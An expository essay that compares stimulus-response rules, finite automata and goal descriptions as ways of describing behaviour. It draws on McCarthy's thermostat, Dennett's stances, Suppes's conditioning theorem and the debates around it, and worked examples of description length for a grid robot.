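# Describing behaviour by stimulus-response rules, automata or goals: when each description is the more useful

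## Three ways to describe the same behaviour

People who study the behaviour of animals, machines or other people describe it in three main ways. They can write stimulus-response rules, which list the response each input produces. They can describe an automaton, whose response depends on both the current input and an internal state left by earlier inputs. Or they can name a goal and expect the system to do whatever serves it. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers of mind have argued over which to use, because the descriptions differ in length, in what someone has to know before using them, and in how accurate they remain when conditions change.

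More than one of these descriptions can be true of the same system. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) contrasts "mechanistic" descriptions, which explain behaviour by an internal state, with descriptions in terms of goals and beliefs. It stresses that these are two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour and do not compete. We still have to decide which description is worth using, and for what. A thermostat is a small enough example to work through in full.

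### A thermostat with a two-degree band

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) took as his smallest example a thermostat that switches the heating one degree either side of the set temperature. When set to 20°C, it turns the heating on below 19, turns it off above 21, and leaves it as it was in between. Engineers build in this behaviour, called hysteresis, because with a single threshold at 20 the heater would switch on and off rapidly whenever the room was near that temperature. Lee and Seshia call this fault chattering in *Introduction to Embedded Systems*.

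A stimulus-response rule fixes the response from the current input alone, and it cannot fully describe the thermostat's behaviour. Here the input is the temperature and the response is heating on or heating off. At 18 degrees the heating is on. It is still on when the room warms to 20, and it goes off at 21.5. When the room cools to 20 again, the heating is off. The same reading goes with two different responses, but a rule based only on the reading can give just one of them. A random rule ("at 20, on half the time") might get the proportion roughly right over a week, but it would make the heating flicker, which the real thermostat does not do.

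Widening the input to include whether the room is warming or cooling doesn't remove the need for memory, because it takes two readings to tell which is happening. The wider rule would be that at 20 the heating is on if the room is warming and off if it is cooling. This rule also relies on the wrong memory, that of an earlier temperature. If someone opens a window on a cold night, the room may cool from 20.5 to 20 with the heating running the whole time, and the rule would wrongly give "off".

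All the thermostat has to carry forward is its own last setting. *Relay Control*, a text on on-off controllers of this kind, gives the rule as a formula. Write T for the current reading, S for the set temperature and d for the tolerance on either side (1 degree here):

- heating on, if T ≤ S − d
- heating off, if T ≥ S + d
- the previous setting, otherwise

(It differs from McCarthy's wording only at exactly 19 and 21.) Because of the last line, no stimulus-response rule can describe the thermostat.

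Whatever a system carries over from past inputs that affects its later responses is its internal state; "a summary of the past", in the words of Lee and Seshia. A finite automaton is a device with finitely many such states, in which the current input and the current state together fix the next state and the output. To specify one, an engineer lists the states, the possible inputs and outputs, the rule for updating, and the state in which the device starts. The thermostat needs two states:

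| Heating now | Reading below 19 | Reading from 19 to 21 | Reading above 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | on | on | off |
| Off | on | off | off |

The starting state matters because a thermostat that someone first plugs in at 20 degrees has no history to go on.

Given that starting state, the table gives the setting after each reading in any sequence of temperatures. A policy is a full specification of what a system does in every circumstance, in whatever form it is written. In principle, one could write this thermostat's policy as an endless list with an entry for every possible sequence of readings since installation. The table's six cells can replace that list because only the latest reading outside the band matters. If that reading was below 19, the heating is on, and if it was above 21, the heating is off.

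### What the goal leaves out and what it adds

A goal description states what a system brings about. The thermostat, for example, keeps the room near 20 degrees. McCarthy describes it with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes nothing else to it, and writes that it has "no opinion" about whether the heat is on or off, or about who won the battle of Waterloo. His reasons for describing machines this way mostly concern those whose inner state nobody can see.

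At the earlier reading of 20, the room is OK, and neither the goal nor the belief determines whether the heating is on. The automaton description does, if the state is known. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) goes further than McCarthy and grants the thermostat, for the sake of argument, a belief about whether the boiler is on or off. Adding that belief lets the goal description determine whether the heating is on, but only because the belief is the automaton's internal state under another name.

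In exchange, the goal description fits thermostats with quite different mechanisms. Lee and Seshia mention a design with a single threshold and a minimum time for which the heater must stay on or off, whatever the temperature. Suppose the minimum is ten minutes, and a draught cools the room to 18.5 two minutes after the heating goes off. The heating stays off for another eight minutes, whereas under the table above it would come on. This device needs its own automaton, with states for the running timer, but "keeps the room near 20" describes both devices. McCarthy concedes that ascribing beliefs to one thermostat brings only a "modest intellectual benefit", but argues that across the class of possible thermostats, the ascribed beliefs vary less than the mechanisms that measure and represent the temperature.

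The automaton also describes only how temperature readings switch the boiler on and off, whereas the goal describes the temperature of the room. Predicting how warm the bedroom will be at midnight from the automaton requires a calculation that also includes the boiler's power, the walls and the weather. The goal immediately gives an answer of about 20 degrees, provided the boiler is powerful enough for the weather.

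### World models and planners

An observer cannot predict anything about the heating from the goal "keep the room near 20" alone. To predict that the heating will be on at 15 degrees, the observer also needs a world model, which is an assumed account of what each action leads to, including what the system can observe. Here the model is that heating warms the room, that the room otherwise cools, and that the thermometer is accurate. The observer also needs a planner, which is a rule that turns a goal and a world model into actions, such as "choose the setting that brings the temperature closer to 20".

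Changing either the goal or the belief changes the prediction. If the thermometer sits in a patch of sunlight on a cold morning and reads 25, the thermostat will not turn on the heating. An observer who assumes that the thermostat has access to the true temperature will wrongly expect it to. McCarthy notes that anyone who wants to allow for errors in the thermometer should ascribe to the thermostat a belief about the temperature, which may be false.

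Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, write out these parts for the general case. Their environment, which plays the role of the world model, gives the probability of each next observation in the light of everything observed and done so far. A utility function is the goal in numerical form. It gives each course of events a value, in their version a number between 0 and 1. The worth of an action is then

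value of an action = expected (utility now + γ × value of what follows),

where γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later utility count for less. The planner takes whichever action has the highest value, and where several tie it chooses among them with equal probability.

For the thermostat, let the utility be 1 while the room is between 19 and 21 and 0 otherwise. At 20, the room will stay in the band for another minute whether or not the heating is on, and there is time to correct later either way. The two actions tie, so the planner in effect chooses at random every minute, and the heating flickers as it did under the random rule. To restore the real thermostat's steadiness, we have to add something to the utility function, such as a small penalty for each switch. The planner will then leave the heating as it is until the room nears the edge of the band, much as the thermostat does.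 But the goal is now "keep the room between 19 and 21 and switch seldom", with a number for the switching penalty. A goal can therefore match an automaton in detail if that detail is written into the goal.

An observer who sees only a system's behaviour may also be unable to tell what its goal is. Suppose the thermostat's goal were to drive the room away from 20 degrees, and its world model were that the boiler cools the room. It would turn the boiler on at 18 degrees to make the room colder, and off at 22 to make it hotter. An ordinary thermostat switches in the same way. McGregor and colleagues accept this consequence. They treat the goal and the assumed environment as a single object, and the assumed environment need not match the real one. They also prove that every system has some description of this sort, though it may be trivial. The existence of a goal description is therefore no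 evidence that a system is special.

A goal description can also lead to an automaton. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) starts from partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), problems in which an agent must act on incomplete information about a changing world. Standard solutions to these problems can be automata whose internal states are correctly updated probabilistic beliefs and whose outputs are the best actions given those beliefs. The automaton and the goal description then use the same parts.

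### Dennett's three stances

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) gives the best-known account of how people choose between such descriptions. He asks how someone might predict the moves of a chess computer. Someone taking the *physical stance* uses the computer's physical state and the laws of nature. Someone taking the *design stance* assumes that the computer works as designed and traces the instructions in its program. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and expects it to act accordingly. Most people take the design stance towards an alarm clock, which they expect to ring at the set time without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. Dennett notes that they would need the physical stance if somebody pumped the clock full of liquid helium. Against a good chess program,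 an opponent has no practical choice but the intentional stance, since even the designers can no longer trace its moves by hand.

These stances only partly match the three descriptions. A goal description belongs to the intentional stance, but one can derive an automaton from either the blueprint or the physics. McGregor and colleagues connect automata with the physical stance. Orseau and colleagues leave out the design stance. They contrast "devices", described by an input-output mapping, with "agents", described by what they optimise, as a step towards calculating the probability that a given system is an agent.

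Orseau and colleagues report Dennett's view that the thermostat is the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. They put it on a "knife edge" because the rule "if temperature is below the command, start heating" and the goal "make sure the temperature is close to the command" are about equally simple. Dennett calls the thermostat a degenerate case. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other inputs and outputs, so there is little reason to say that its states concern heat in particular. If it also had several ways of detecting cold, bought its own fuel and checked the weather stripping, it would suit fewer and fewer other jobs, and talk of its beliefs about the room would have more content.

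Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would allow talk of wants and beliefs only where it unifies episodes that nothing simpler unifies. If an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, a stimulus-response rule covers every episode, and "it wants food" adds nothing. If it gets food in many different ways, in response to many sights and smells, food may be the only thing the episodes have in common. In his view, thermostats fail this test, so it is too generous to count them as even a degenerate case of having wants and beliefs.

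Bennett seems to be right about a single thermostat. Strictly, describing its behaviour takes an automaton rather than a stimulus-response rule, but the automaton's table has only six cells, which is hardly a mass of disparate episodes. The argument for describing behaviour by a goal is stronger for thermostats in general, because their tables differ. Dennett also has his own safeguard against empty attributions of belief and desire. One could say that the lectern in a lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. But everybody already knew that the lectern would stay put, and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit, so the description adds no predictive power.

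### What a description is for

How useful a description is depends on who is using it. Dennett matches his stances to roles: the intentional stance for the chess computer's opponent, the design stance for the person redesigning it, and the physical stance for the person repairing it. In practice, a repair may draw on more than one. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken; a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. Thinking in terms of goals and beliefs gave him a short list of possible causes, and the plumber then dealt with the valve as a physical part.

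A builder needs the automaton, or something equally definite. Lee and Seshia consider it a major advantage of such models that they define every possible behaviour, including cases that an informal description omits. Their example is a device that counts the cars in a garage. The informal description doesn't specify what happens if a car leaves when the count is already zero. In the automaton the count stays at zero, and an engineer can check whether that is the intended behaviour. For explaining behaviour, the more useful description depends on the question. The automaton explains why a thermostat had the heating on at 20 degrees, since the heating was on a minute earlier and the room had not yet passed 21. If someone asks why the heating ran all night, it is more useful to refer to the goal and say that the thermostat was keeping the room near 20 while a window was left open.

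Predicting behaviour in new conditions is the hardest use, and neither description is always better for it. If we move the thermostat and its boiler to a house with thinner walls, the goal is more useful, because we can predict without redoing the calculation that the room will still be near 20, provided the boiler is powerful enough. If we instead wire the same thermostat to an air conditioner in place of the boiler, someone who reasons from the goal and from what air conditioners do will expect the machine to run when the room is above 21. It will actually start when the room falls below 19, and go on cooling a room that is already cold. The six-cell table, with "heating" replaced by "cooling", predicts this correctly.

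## From stimulus-response rules to automata with internal state

A thermostat has to remember only its last setting, but psychologists have disagreed more about how much memory they have to assume in animals and people. From the mid-1930s to the mid-1950s, stimulus-response theory dominated much of experimental psychology. It explains behaviour by the connections an animal forms between stimuli and responses when an experimenter rewards or corrects it. The linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) attacked this approach in a review of B. F. Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*. He argued that anyone who wants to predict what a complex organism or machine will do should expect to need to know its internal structure as well as the stimuli that reach it. Many linguists later claimed that no stimulus-response theory could explain any essential part of language learning, even in principle.

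The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought this claim far too strong. In *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata* (1969), he set out to prove that an animal that obeys ordinary laws of conditioning can learn to behave like any finite automaton. He wanted only to refute the "in principle" part of the claim, and did not suggest that children learn their first language this way.

### A maze that requires memory

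Like the description of the thermostat, Suppes's formal definition of a finite automaton consists of states, inputs, a starting state and a rule for updating the state. The rule is a function M that gives the next state, M(s, σ), for every state s and input σ. Instead of a separate output, the definition has a set of final states, and the automaton accepts a string of inputs if it finishes in one of them. Suppes assumes that an observer can see which state the automaton is in, an assumption that later caused problems.

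Suppes uses the definition to order experiments. In classical conditioning, where a dog might learn to salivate at a bell, the automaton has one input and one state. A discrimination experiment has several inputs, such as a black and a white card, and the animal learns a different response to each. The response depends only on the card in front of the animal, so a stimulus-response rule describes the whole performance. Memory first matters when there are at least two inputs and two states, and the next state depends on both the current input and the current state. In Suppes's view, people who thought conditioning could produce only simple reflexes had mistaken the limits of the experiments psychologists happened to run for the limits of the theory.

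His example of an automaton with memory is a rat in a maze. At each choice point the rat finds a black or a white card and turns left or right. The experimenter rewards these turns:

| Last turn | Black card | White card |
|---|---|---|
| Left | left | right |
| Right | right | left |

A black card therefore means "repeat your last turn" and a white card means "switch". Suppose that the rat has just turned left and then meets eight cards:

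| Choice point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | black | white | black | white | white | black | white | black |
| Correct turn | left | right | right | left | right | right | left | left |

Two of the four black cards go with left turns and two with right turns, and the same is true of the white cards. If the experimenter picks the cards by tossing a coin, someone who sees only the current card will guess the turn correctly half the time in a long maze, which is no better than guessing without seeing the card.

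Remembering the last few cards does not help either. After a start on the left, the correct turn is left if the number of white cards so far is even and right if it is odd. Missing one white card, however long ago, reverses every later prediction. An observer of the thermostat can recover from a missed reading, because any later reading outside the thermostat's band makes all the earlier ones irrelevant. In the maze, an observer who sees the rat's last turn can also forget all the earlier cards. So can the rat, which is why a maze of a thousand choice points is no harder for it than a maze of ten.

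Suppes's colleagues disagreed about whether rats would learn this schedule, but most were confident that pigeons could learn to respond like a two-state automaton. Suppes reports in a footnote that Phoebe Diebold and Ebbey Ebbesen had already trained two pigeons to do so, over runs of several hundred responses and with an error rate well under 1%. This is weaker evidence of memory than it first appears, because there were only two birds and because the experimenters gave them an external signal of their previous response to reduce the load on memory. With that signal, a bird needs only to distinguish four combinations of signal and stimulus. The bird and the apparatus together behaved as a two-state automaton, but the apparatus may have provided all the memory this required.

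### Suppes's theorem

The theory of conditioning that Suppes uses makes few assumptions. On each trial the animal samples some of the stimuli present. Each stimulus can be connected to at most one response. When the experimenter reinforces a response, each sampled stimulus not already connected to it becomes connected with a fixed probability c, whatever happened on earlier trials. The animal then responds according to the connections it has, and guesses where it has none.

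If the animal connects turns with the cards alone, it never masters the maze. Suppose it learns each connection at once (c = 1). It has just turned left and meets a white card, and the experimenter reinforces a right turn, so the animal connects white with right. If it then turns right and meets another white card, it will turn right again, although the correct turn is left. The experimenter's correction connects white with left, which is wrong the next time a white card follows a left turn. The connection keeps changing as long as training lasts.

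Suppes avoids this by making the stimulus a pattern of the animal's previous response and the current card. He justifies this by the older idea that each response produces its own stimulus. For example, a rat that has just turned left can presumably feel that it has. The maze has four such patterns (left-black, left-white, right-black and right-white). Each always goes with the same correct turn, so four stable connections are enough. The automaton's internal state is now the animal's last response, which forms part of the next stimulus.

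Suppes at first identified the automaton's state with what the animal has learned so far, but he came to see that this was a mistake. What an animal has learned determines which automaton it is. Learning changes the entries in the table, whereas a change of state only moves the animal to another row of the same table.

Suppes treats responses as states and proves that for every connected finite automaton, some stimulus-response model becomes isomorphic to it in the limit of endless training. "Connected" means that some string of inputs leads from the starting state to each of the others, so the restriction excludes only automata with unreachable states, which never affect behaviour. "Isomorphic" means that the model has one response for each state and one stimulus for each input, with the same transition table. The animal may begin with no connections between stimuli and responses.

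The proof is easiest to follow by counting patterns. An automaton with p states and m inputs has mp of them, and Suppes adds a start-up signal that returns the animal to the initial state. The experimenter reinforces only the correct response, so the animal forms no wrong connections and the number of patterns it has learned never falls. Every stimulus has some chance of appearing on each trial, and every response has some chance of occurring while the animal is guessing. Inputs can also lead to every state, so any unlearned pattern can appear. The chance that it appears and is learned never falls below some fixed positive number, so the animal eventually learns all the patterns with probability 1.

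The trained rat is an automaton whose state is its last response. It does not follow a stimulus-response rule in the strict sense, because the card alone does not determine which way it turns. Suppes's theorem establishes that conditioning can build such an automaton provided that the animal's responses can serve as its memory, so it does not show that memory is unnecessary.

### When the response does not reveal the state

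Anyone who sees the rat's last turn in the maze knows its state. The philosopher R. J. Nelson had argued in 1969 that nobody can describe how some automata behave without referring to their internal states, which seemed to contradict Suppes's theorem. Nelson's *Behaviorism, finite automata, and stimulus response theory* (1975) removed the contradiction. A review of the paper explains that Suppes's automata are acceptors, which start in a prescribed state and have no output apart from the state itself. Nelson was concerned with transducers, which have a separate output and can start in any state. He argued that Suppes's learning models are not adequate for transducers.

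Suppes's own paper contains a transducer. To describe how schoolchildren add two numbers column by column, he adds an output function to his definition, and calls the change inessential. The state k is the carry, which starts at 0. The input is the pair of digits (m, n) in the current column, and the rules are:

- digit written = (k + m + n) mod 10
- next state = 1 if k + m + n is more than 9, and 0 otherwise

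For 47 + 15, the child adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1. The next column is 4 + 1 plus the carry, so the next digit is 6. For 41 + 11, the child adds 1 and 1 and also writes 2, but carries nothing, so the next digit is 5. In both sums the last response was 2 and the current stimulus is the pair (4, 1), yet the correct responses differ. The patterns that solved the maze do not work here, because the written digit does not show whether there is a carry. Suppes mentions a remedy, saying the carry aloud, and observes that most teachers make beginners do this. The spoken carry is a response that shows the state, but the state is hidden again once the child stops saying it.

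Nelson also concluded that a scientist who knows the whole transition table and output table of such a device, and so can explain its behaviour, may still be unable to predict what it will do next. Prediction also requires the device's complete history or some indirect evidence of its present state. For example, someone who knows how addition works and sees a child write 2 and move on to the column 4 + 1 cannot tell whether the child will write 5 or 6 without having seen the previous column.

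Suppes (1975), in *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism*, accepted Nelson's analysis and wrote that there was "no real issue between us". He conceded that he had moved too quickly in identifying internal states with outputs. But he thought the main limitation of his theorem was its assumption about reinforcement, which requires the experimenter to indicate the correct response after every response the animal makes. A child who gives the wrong answer to 7 + 5 is told "12" rather than just "wrong, try again". The experimenter cannot correct responses without observing them, so the theorem could not apply to a learner who works things out silently.

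With his student William Rottmayer, Suppes therefore developed a version with much less informative feedback. The learner looks at a line drawing, such as a triangle with one side extended, and makes a series of unobserved internal responses before saying whether the drawing belongs to a certain class. The only feedback is whether that final answer was right. If it was, stimuli sampled along the way may become connected to the responses that followed them. If it was wrong, existing connections may dissolve. Even so, for any class of drawings that a finite automaton can recognise, some stimulus-response model can learn to recognise it.

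This result is weaker than the 1969 theorem because the trained model gives the same answers as the automaton but may reach them by different internal steps. This is to be expected, since the feedback concerns only the answers. Suppes also remarked that whether to call the unseen steps implicit responses or internal states is a matter of terminology. By 1975, then, Suppes, the leading defender of stimulus-response theory, was willing to assume as much internal state as his opponents wanted.

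### Plans made of tests and operations

Psychologists who wanted to explain behaviour by plans also attacked stimulus-response theory. *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960) by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, sides with Edward Tolman, who held that a rat finds its way by a tentative map of its surroundings. But it takes seriously Edwin Guthrie's complaint that such a theory leaves the rat "buried in thought", since a map that shows where the food is does not by itself make the rat go there. Tolman had in effect supplied a world model without a planner, and Miller, Galanter and Pribram wanted to fill the gap between knowledge and action.

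They proposed the TOTE unit, whose name stands for test, operate, test, exit. Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, define it as a test of whether the situation matches an internal criterion, joined in a loop to an operation that is meant to reduce any difference. The loop repeats until the two match. The classic example, which *Information Processing Theory (G. Miller)* summarises, is hammering a nail:

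1. Test whether the nail is flush with the surface. If it is, stop.
2. If the nail sticks up, test whether the hammer is raised. If it is not, raise it.
3. Strike, and go back to step 1.

Hammering, the operation in the large loop, contains a smaller loop for raising the hammer. Repeatedly breaking operations down into TOTE units in this way produces a hierarchy.

A TOTE unit combines a goal with an automaton. The first test specifies the goal, that the nail should be flush, and the other steps fix the means, so we can predict the carpenter's next action without working it out from the goal. Fixing the means is a drawback when they fail. If the head flies off the hammer, someone who follows the list above will expect the carpenter to strike with the bare handle, whereas someone who predicts from the goal will expect the carpenter to look for another tool.

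The hammering loop needs hardly any memory. A carpenter who can see the nail and the hammer could follow a stimulus-response rule with three entries: stop when the nail is flush, raise the hammer when it is down, and strike when it is up. Memory becomes necessary when hammering is part of a larger job. If the carpenter has to hang a picture in the hall and then mend a shelf in the kitchen, a flush nail does not show which task comes next. Miller and Chomsky consider the ability to postpone parts of a task, and return to them in the right order, characteristic of complicated behaviour. They describe a TOTE hierarchy as a plan that the system is trying to carry out, and the postponed parts as its intentions.

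They also show how to turn any such flow chart into a finite automaton. Each operation becomes a point with one arrow leading out of it, and each test becomes a point with two. Every TOTE hierarchy in this sense is therefore a finite automaton, and Suppes concludes as a corollary that, for each one, some stimulus-response model comes to match it in the limit. He expected psychologists and philosophers to be less happy with this result than with the theorem, because it reduces one well-defined sense of intention, plan and purpose to stimulus-response connections.

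This is a weak sense of purpose, however. Miller and Chomsky point out that every finite automaton can also be translated into an equivalent generalised TOTE hierarchy, so the two-state rat in the maze and the thermostat both have a "plan". People usually take purpose to include finding new means when the old ones fail, which the corollary does not address. Some goal-directed behaviour also does not divide naturally into tests and operations. *A biopsychosocial model based on negative feedback and control* gives the example of steering a car, in which the driver adjusts continuously rather than in separate stages.

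### Eight components with four states each

Michael Arbib, an automata theorist, criticised Suppes's theorem in the same year. Suppes (1969) replied in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Automata and TOTE Hierarchies* and regarded one objection as especially serious. Arbib doubted that any organism would have time to learn all the connections a large automaton requires. His example was a TOTE hierarchy with eight components, each with four possible states.

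Describing the hierarchy as a single automaton requires a separate state for every combination of component states. Eight components with four states each have 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, so with two possible inputs the transition table has 131,072 entries. Describing the components separately can be far shorter. If each component reacts only to the input, its own state and the state of one neighbour, its table has 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 entries, and the eight tables together have 256. A ninth component would add 32 entries to this description but would quadruple the size of the single table.

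An engineer can keep the eight small tables instead of using the single long one. Suppes's learner can't, because it forms a separate connection for each pattern of state and stimulus, and at most one on each trial. Even if all 131,072 patterns turn up equally often, in random order, and the learner masters each one the first time it appears, learning them all takes about 1.6 million trials on average. At one trial every ten seconds, that is six months without a break.

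Suppes did not dispute that a learner would run out of time if it had to acquire a very large number of states individually. He objected that Arbib had not proved that any real cognitive task requires so many, and accused him of offering "negative dogma" in place of a negative proof. The objection is fair up to a point, since the eight components were an invented example. Suppes conjectured that the number of states needed for any cognitive task would prove much smaller than anyone had thought.

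Suppes's best example is column addition, which needs only two internal states, one for a carry and one for no carry. There are 100 possible pairs of digits, so the table has 200 entries, which are enough to add two numbers of any length. A list that gave the answer to each whole problem would need a million entries just for pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. A well-chosen internal state can therefore make a description much shorter. It also makes the description more informative about mistakes. A child who forgets the carry in 47 + 15 will write 52. Suppes builds a model that gives errors in carrying and errors in writing digits separate probabilities, so it predicts which columns will go wrong most often.

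The example gives less support to his theory of learning. The carry is a good choice of state because someone worked out long ago that it is all an adder has to remember. In the 1969 theorem, the experimenter knows the automaton's table in advance and reinforces every step. That explains how a pupil could learn a procedure from a teacher who already knows it, but not how anybody finds a small set of states to begin with.

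Suppes also argued that far fewer states occur than are possible. Flipping a coin 100 times has 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, more than the whole population of the world could get through if it did nothing but flip coins, yet anybody can do the 100 flips. He argued that a learner likewise need not form a connection for every pattern that could arise.

This helps when the same few patterns keep recurring, but not when new ones keep appearing, because under Suppes's own assumptions the learner can only guess when it meets a pattern for which it has no connection. With eight components, a new combination may be made up entirely of familiar parts. Someone who has learned the eight small tables will respond to it correctly, but a learner who treats each combination as a separate stimulus can't use its experience of the others. The coin-flipper doesn't have this problem, because the outcomes of earlier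 flips don't affect how to flip the coin next.

Arbib also worried that an organism's input channels would be overloaded if they had to carry the current state of the whole hierarchy as well as the outside stimuli. Suppes doubted this, and he seems to be right, because identifying one of 65,536 states takes only 16 bits, two for each component. The difficulty is instead the number of connections to learn.

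In a short rejoinder, Arbib argued that the corollary about TOTE hierarchies holds only for simple hierarchies that meet certain conditions. He also said he was "charmed" that stimulus-response theorists would accept vastly more states in their account of learning to avoid assuming a few internal states. For an automaton with p states and m inputs, Suppes's account allows for p × 2^((m+1)p) stages of learning. This comes to 128 for the maze, or 64 after Suppes's simplification. For the eight components with two inputs, the number has more than 59,000 digits.

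This remark is less damaging than it sounds, because the 64 stages for the maze are all the combinations of five yes-or-no facts (whether the rat has learned each of the four patterns and the start-up signal) with its last turn. Arbib treats every combination as a separate stage, just as a single table lists every combination of the eight components' states, and the huge number comes from counting this way. No animal has to learn the stages or pass through most of them. It does have to learn the patterns, and the original objection still holds for those.

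### Learning a rule or a list

Suppes's theorem concerns what stimulus-response connections can express once the previous response counts as a stimulus, and Arbib's criticism doesn't overturn it. How many connections a task takes and how long they take to learn are separate questions, even for tasks that need no memory. *A neural model of hierarchical reinforcement learning* describes one such task, in which people see a shape and press one of three buttons. The shapes come in two colours, three forms and three orientations, which makes 18 stimuli. In one version, the experimenters assign a button to each stimulus arbitrarily, so there are 18 separate facts to learn. In the other, the form determines the button if the shape has one colour, and the orientation determines it if the shape has the other. A stimulus-response rule can describe either version in full, but for the second it is enough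 to know six facts, three about form and three about orientation, and which colour goes with form and which with orientation.

Some evidence suggests that people look for this kind of structure without prompting. In one experiment in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, ten participants made deliveries in an imaginary town with a bottleneck in its layout. The experimenters then asked them to pick out, in any order, the locations on the shortest route between two places. The participants strongly tended to choose the bottleneck first, which suggests that they divided the journey into parts instead of planning it one step at a time. The experiment tested planning in a town they had already learned, so it is only indirect evidence about how people learn.

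By 1975, Suppes had come to think that theorems about the limit of endless training reveal little about real learning. He compared them to the theory of computable functions, which leaves most questions about actual computers unanswered. He wrote that a satisfactory theory should roughly predict the trial on which a learner makes the last mistake. A theory that put people's last mistakes orders of magnitude too late would need more work. He expected progress to come from learners that build their own hierarchy of subroutines, storing the solution to each problem under a name for use in later ones.

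## Why a short statement of a goal can replace a very large table

Column addition needs a table of only 200 entries because somebody chose its internal state well. A goal instead shortens a description by leaving out the entries, so whoever uses it has to work them out from a world model and a planner. How much this shortens the description depends on how long the table was and whether a short rule could also have replaced it.

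### A robot on an open grid

A robot on a 10 by 10 grid sees its own cell and its target's cell, and at each step it moves one cell left, right, up or down. The robot can be in any of 100 cells and the target in any of the other 99, so an explicit table of its behaviour has 100 × 99 = 9,900 entries. Each entry needs two bits to specify one of four moves, so the table takes 19,800 bits.

The goal description is "reach the target by the shortest path". The world model is that each move shifts the robot by one cell, unless the edge of the grid stops it. The planner turns these into a move as follows:

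1. Write 0 in the target's cell.
2. Write 1 in every cell next to it, 2 in every unnumbered cell next to one of those, and so on until no more cells can get a number.
3. Move to a neighbouring cell whose number is one lower than that of the robot's own cell.

Following these steps for all 9,900 situations and writing down the moves produces the table. A compact Python program for the whole procedure takes about 300 characters. At eight bits per character, that is 2,400 bits, about an eighth of the length of the table.

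On an open grid, though, a stimulus-response rule does just as well. The robot goes left if the target is to its left, right if the target is to its right, and otherwise up or down towards it. It again takes a shortest path every time, and the rule fits into about 80 characters, or 640 bits. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains why rules like this can be so short. It defines the description length of a policy as the smallest number of bits that encode it in a given scheme. Where a policy gives the same action throughout a large region, we need to specify only the region's boundary and one action. The robot needs only four regions, for targets to its left, to its right, directly above and directly below.

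The goal also leaves some moves undecided that the rule specifies. In 8,100 of the 9,900 situations, the target is in a different row and a different column from the robot, so two moves are equally good. If the robot always moves sideways first, adding that to the goal description removes the ambiguity. If its choice in each of these situations is fixed but arbitrary, an observer needs another 8,100 bits to predict every move, however the goal is stated.

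### Blocked cells

If any of the other 98 cells may be blocked, and the robot sees the whole layout, there are 2⁹⁸ layouts for each pair of positions. The table then grows to 9,900 × 2⁹⁸ entries, or about 3 × 10³³. The count includes layouts that cut the robot off from its target, for which any entry will do. A machine that wrote a billion entries a second would need about 10¹⁷ years to finish the table.

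The short rule no longer works when the robot is in a dead end, with the target somewhere to its right and blocked cells to its right, above it and below it. The rule sends the robot into the wall on the right forever. Adding the clause "if the way is blocked, try another direction" gets it one cell out to the left, but the target is still to the right, so the robot goes straight back in.

The rule is hard to patch because the best move can depend on distant cells. Suppose a wall with a single gap separates the robot from the target. The robot should go up if the gap is at the top and down if it is at the bottom. Moving the gap from top to bottom changes only two cells, both far from the robot, but reverses the correct move.

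The goal "reach the target by the shortest path" needs no change when some cells are blocked. The world model needs one more clause, that blocked cells stop the robot, and the planner numbers only the open cells. The 300-character program already has room for this.

| Description | Open grid | Any layout of blocked cells |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit table | 19,800 bits | about 6 × 10³³ bits |
| Short reactive rule | about 640 bits | does not work |
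| Goal, world model and planner | about 2,400 bits | about 2,400 bits |

### Small changes in behaviour

A goal is also easier to change. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) considered how a machine might learn arbitrary new behaviour. The only known method was to have it generate and test behaviours, each written as a nerve net (a network of simplified neurons), a Turing machine or an ordinary computer program. McCarthy expected very few of these behaviours to be interesting. He thought the greater difficulty was that interesting changes in behaviour that are small when described at a high level have no simple counterpart in any of these notations. He compared this to human genes being a set of blueprints, in which a mutation would usually produce a wart or two parts that failed to meet.

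Changing the robot's target shows what he meant. Suppose the target is a charging point in the bottom left corner of an open grid of 100 cells, and the robot's table covers only that target. Every entry is "left" or "down". If the owner moves the charging point to the top right corner, every shortest path begins with "right" or "up", so the owner has to change the entries for all 98 cells other than the two corners. In the goal description, the owner changes only the name of the target cell, which takes seven bits.

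McCarthy proposed the "advice taker", a program that people would instruct mainly by describing the situation and saying what they wanted. He granted that a machine carries out step-by-step commands faster, and that such commands do not assume it knows anything beforehand. But descriptions of a situation can draw on what the machine already knows.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to recover a reward function, which is a utility function that scores each step, from the behaviour of a system that optimises it. Ng and Russell (2000) gave several methods for doing this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their broader claim for goals, that the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition" of a task is its reward function rather than a policy.

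The case for "transferable" is strong. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes to Russell the argument that even slight changes in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, cause problems for a policy copied from someone else. Suppose the target on the grid is four cells to the robot's right, and the three cells in between become so slippery that half of all attempts to enter them fail. The direct route now takes seven attempts on average, so a detour of six steps is quicker. The reward function (the robot loses one point for each attempt until it reaches the target) does not change, but the old table still sends the robot across the slippery floor.

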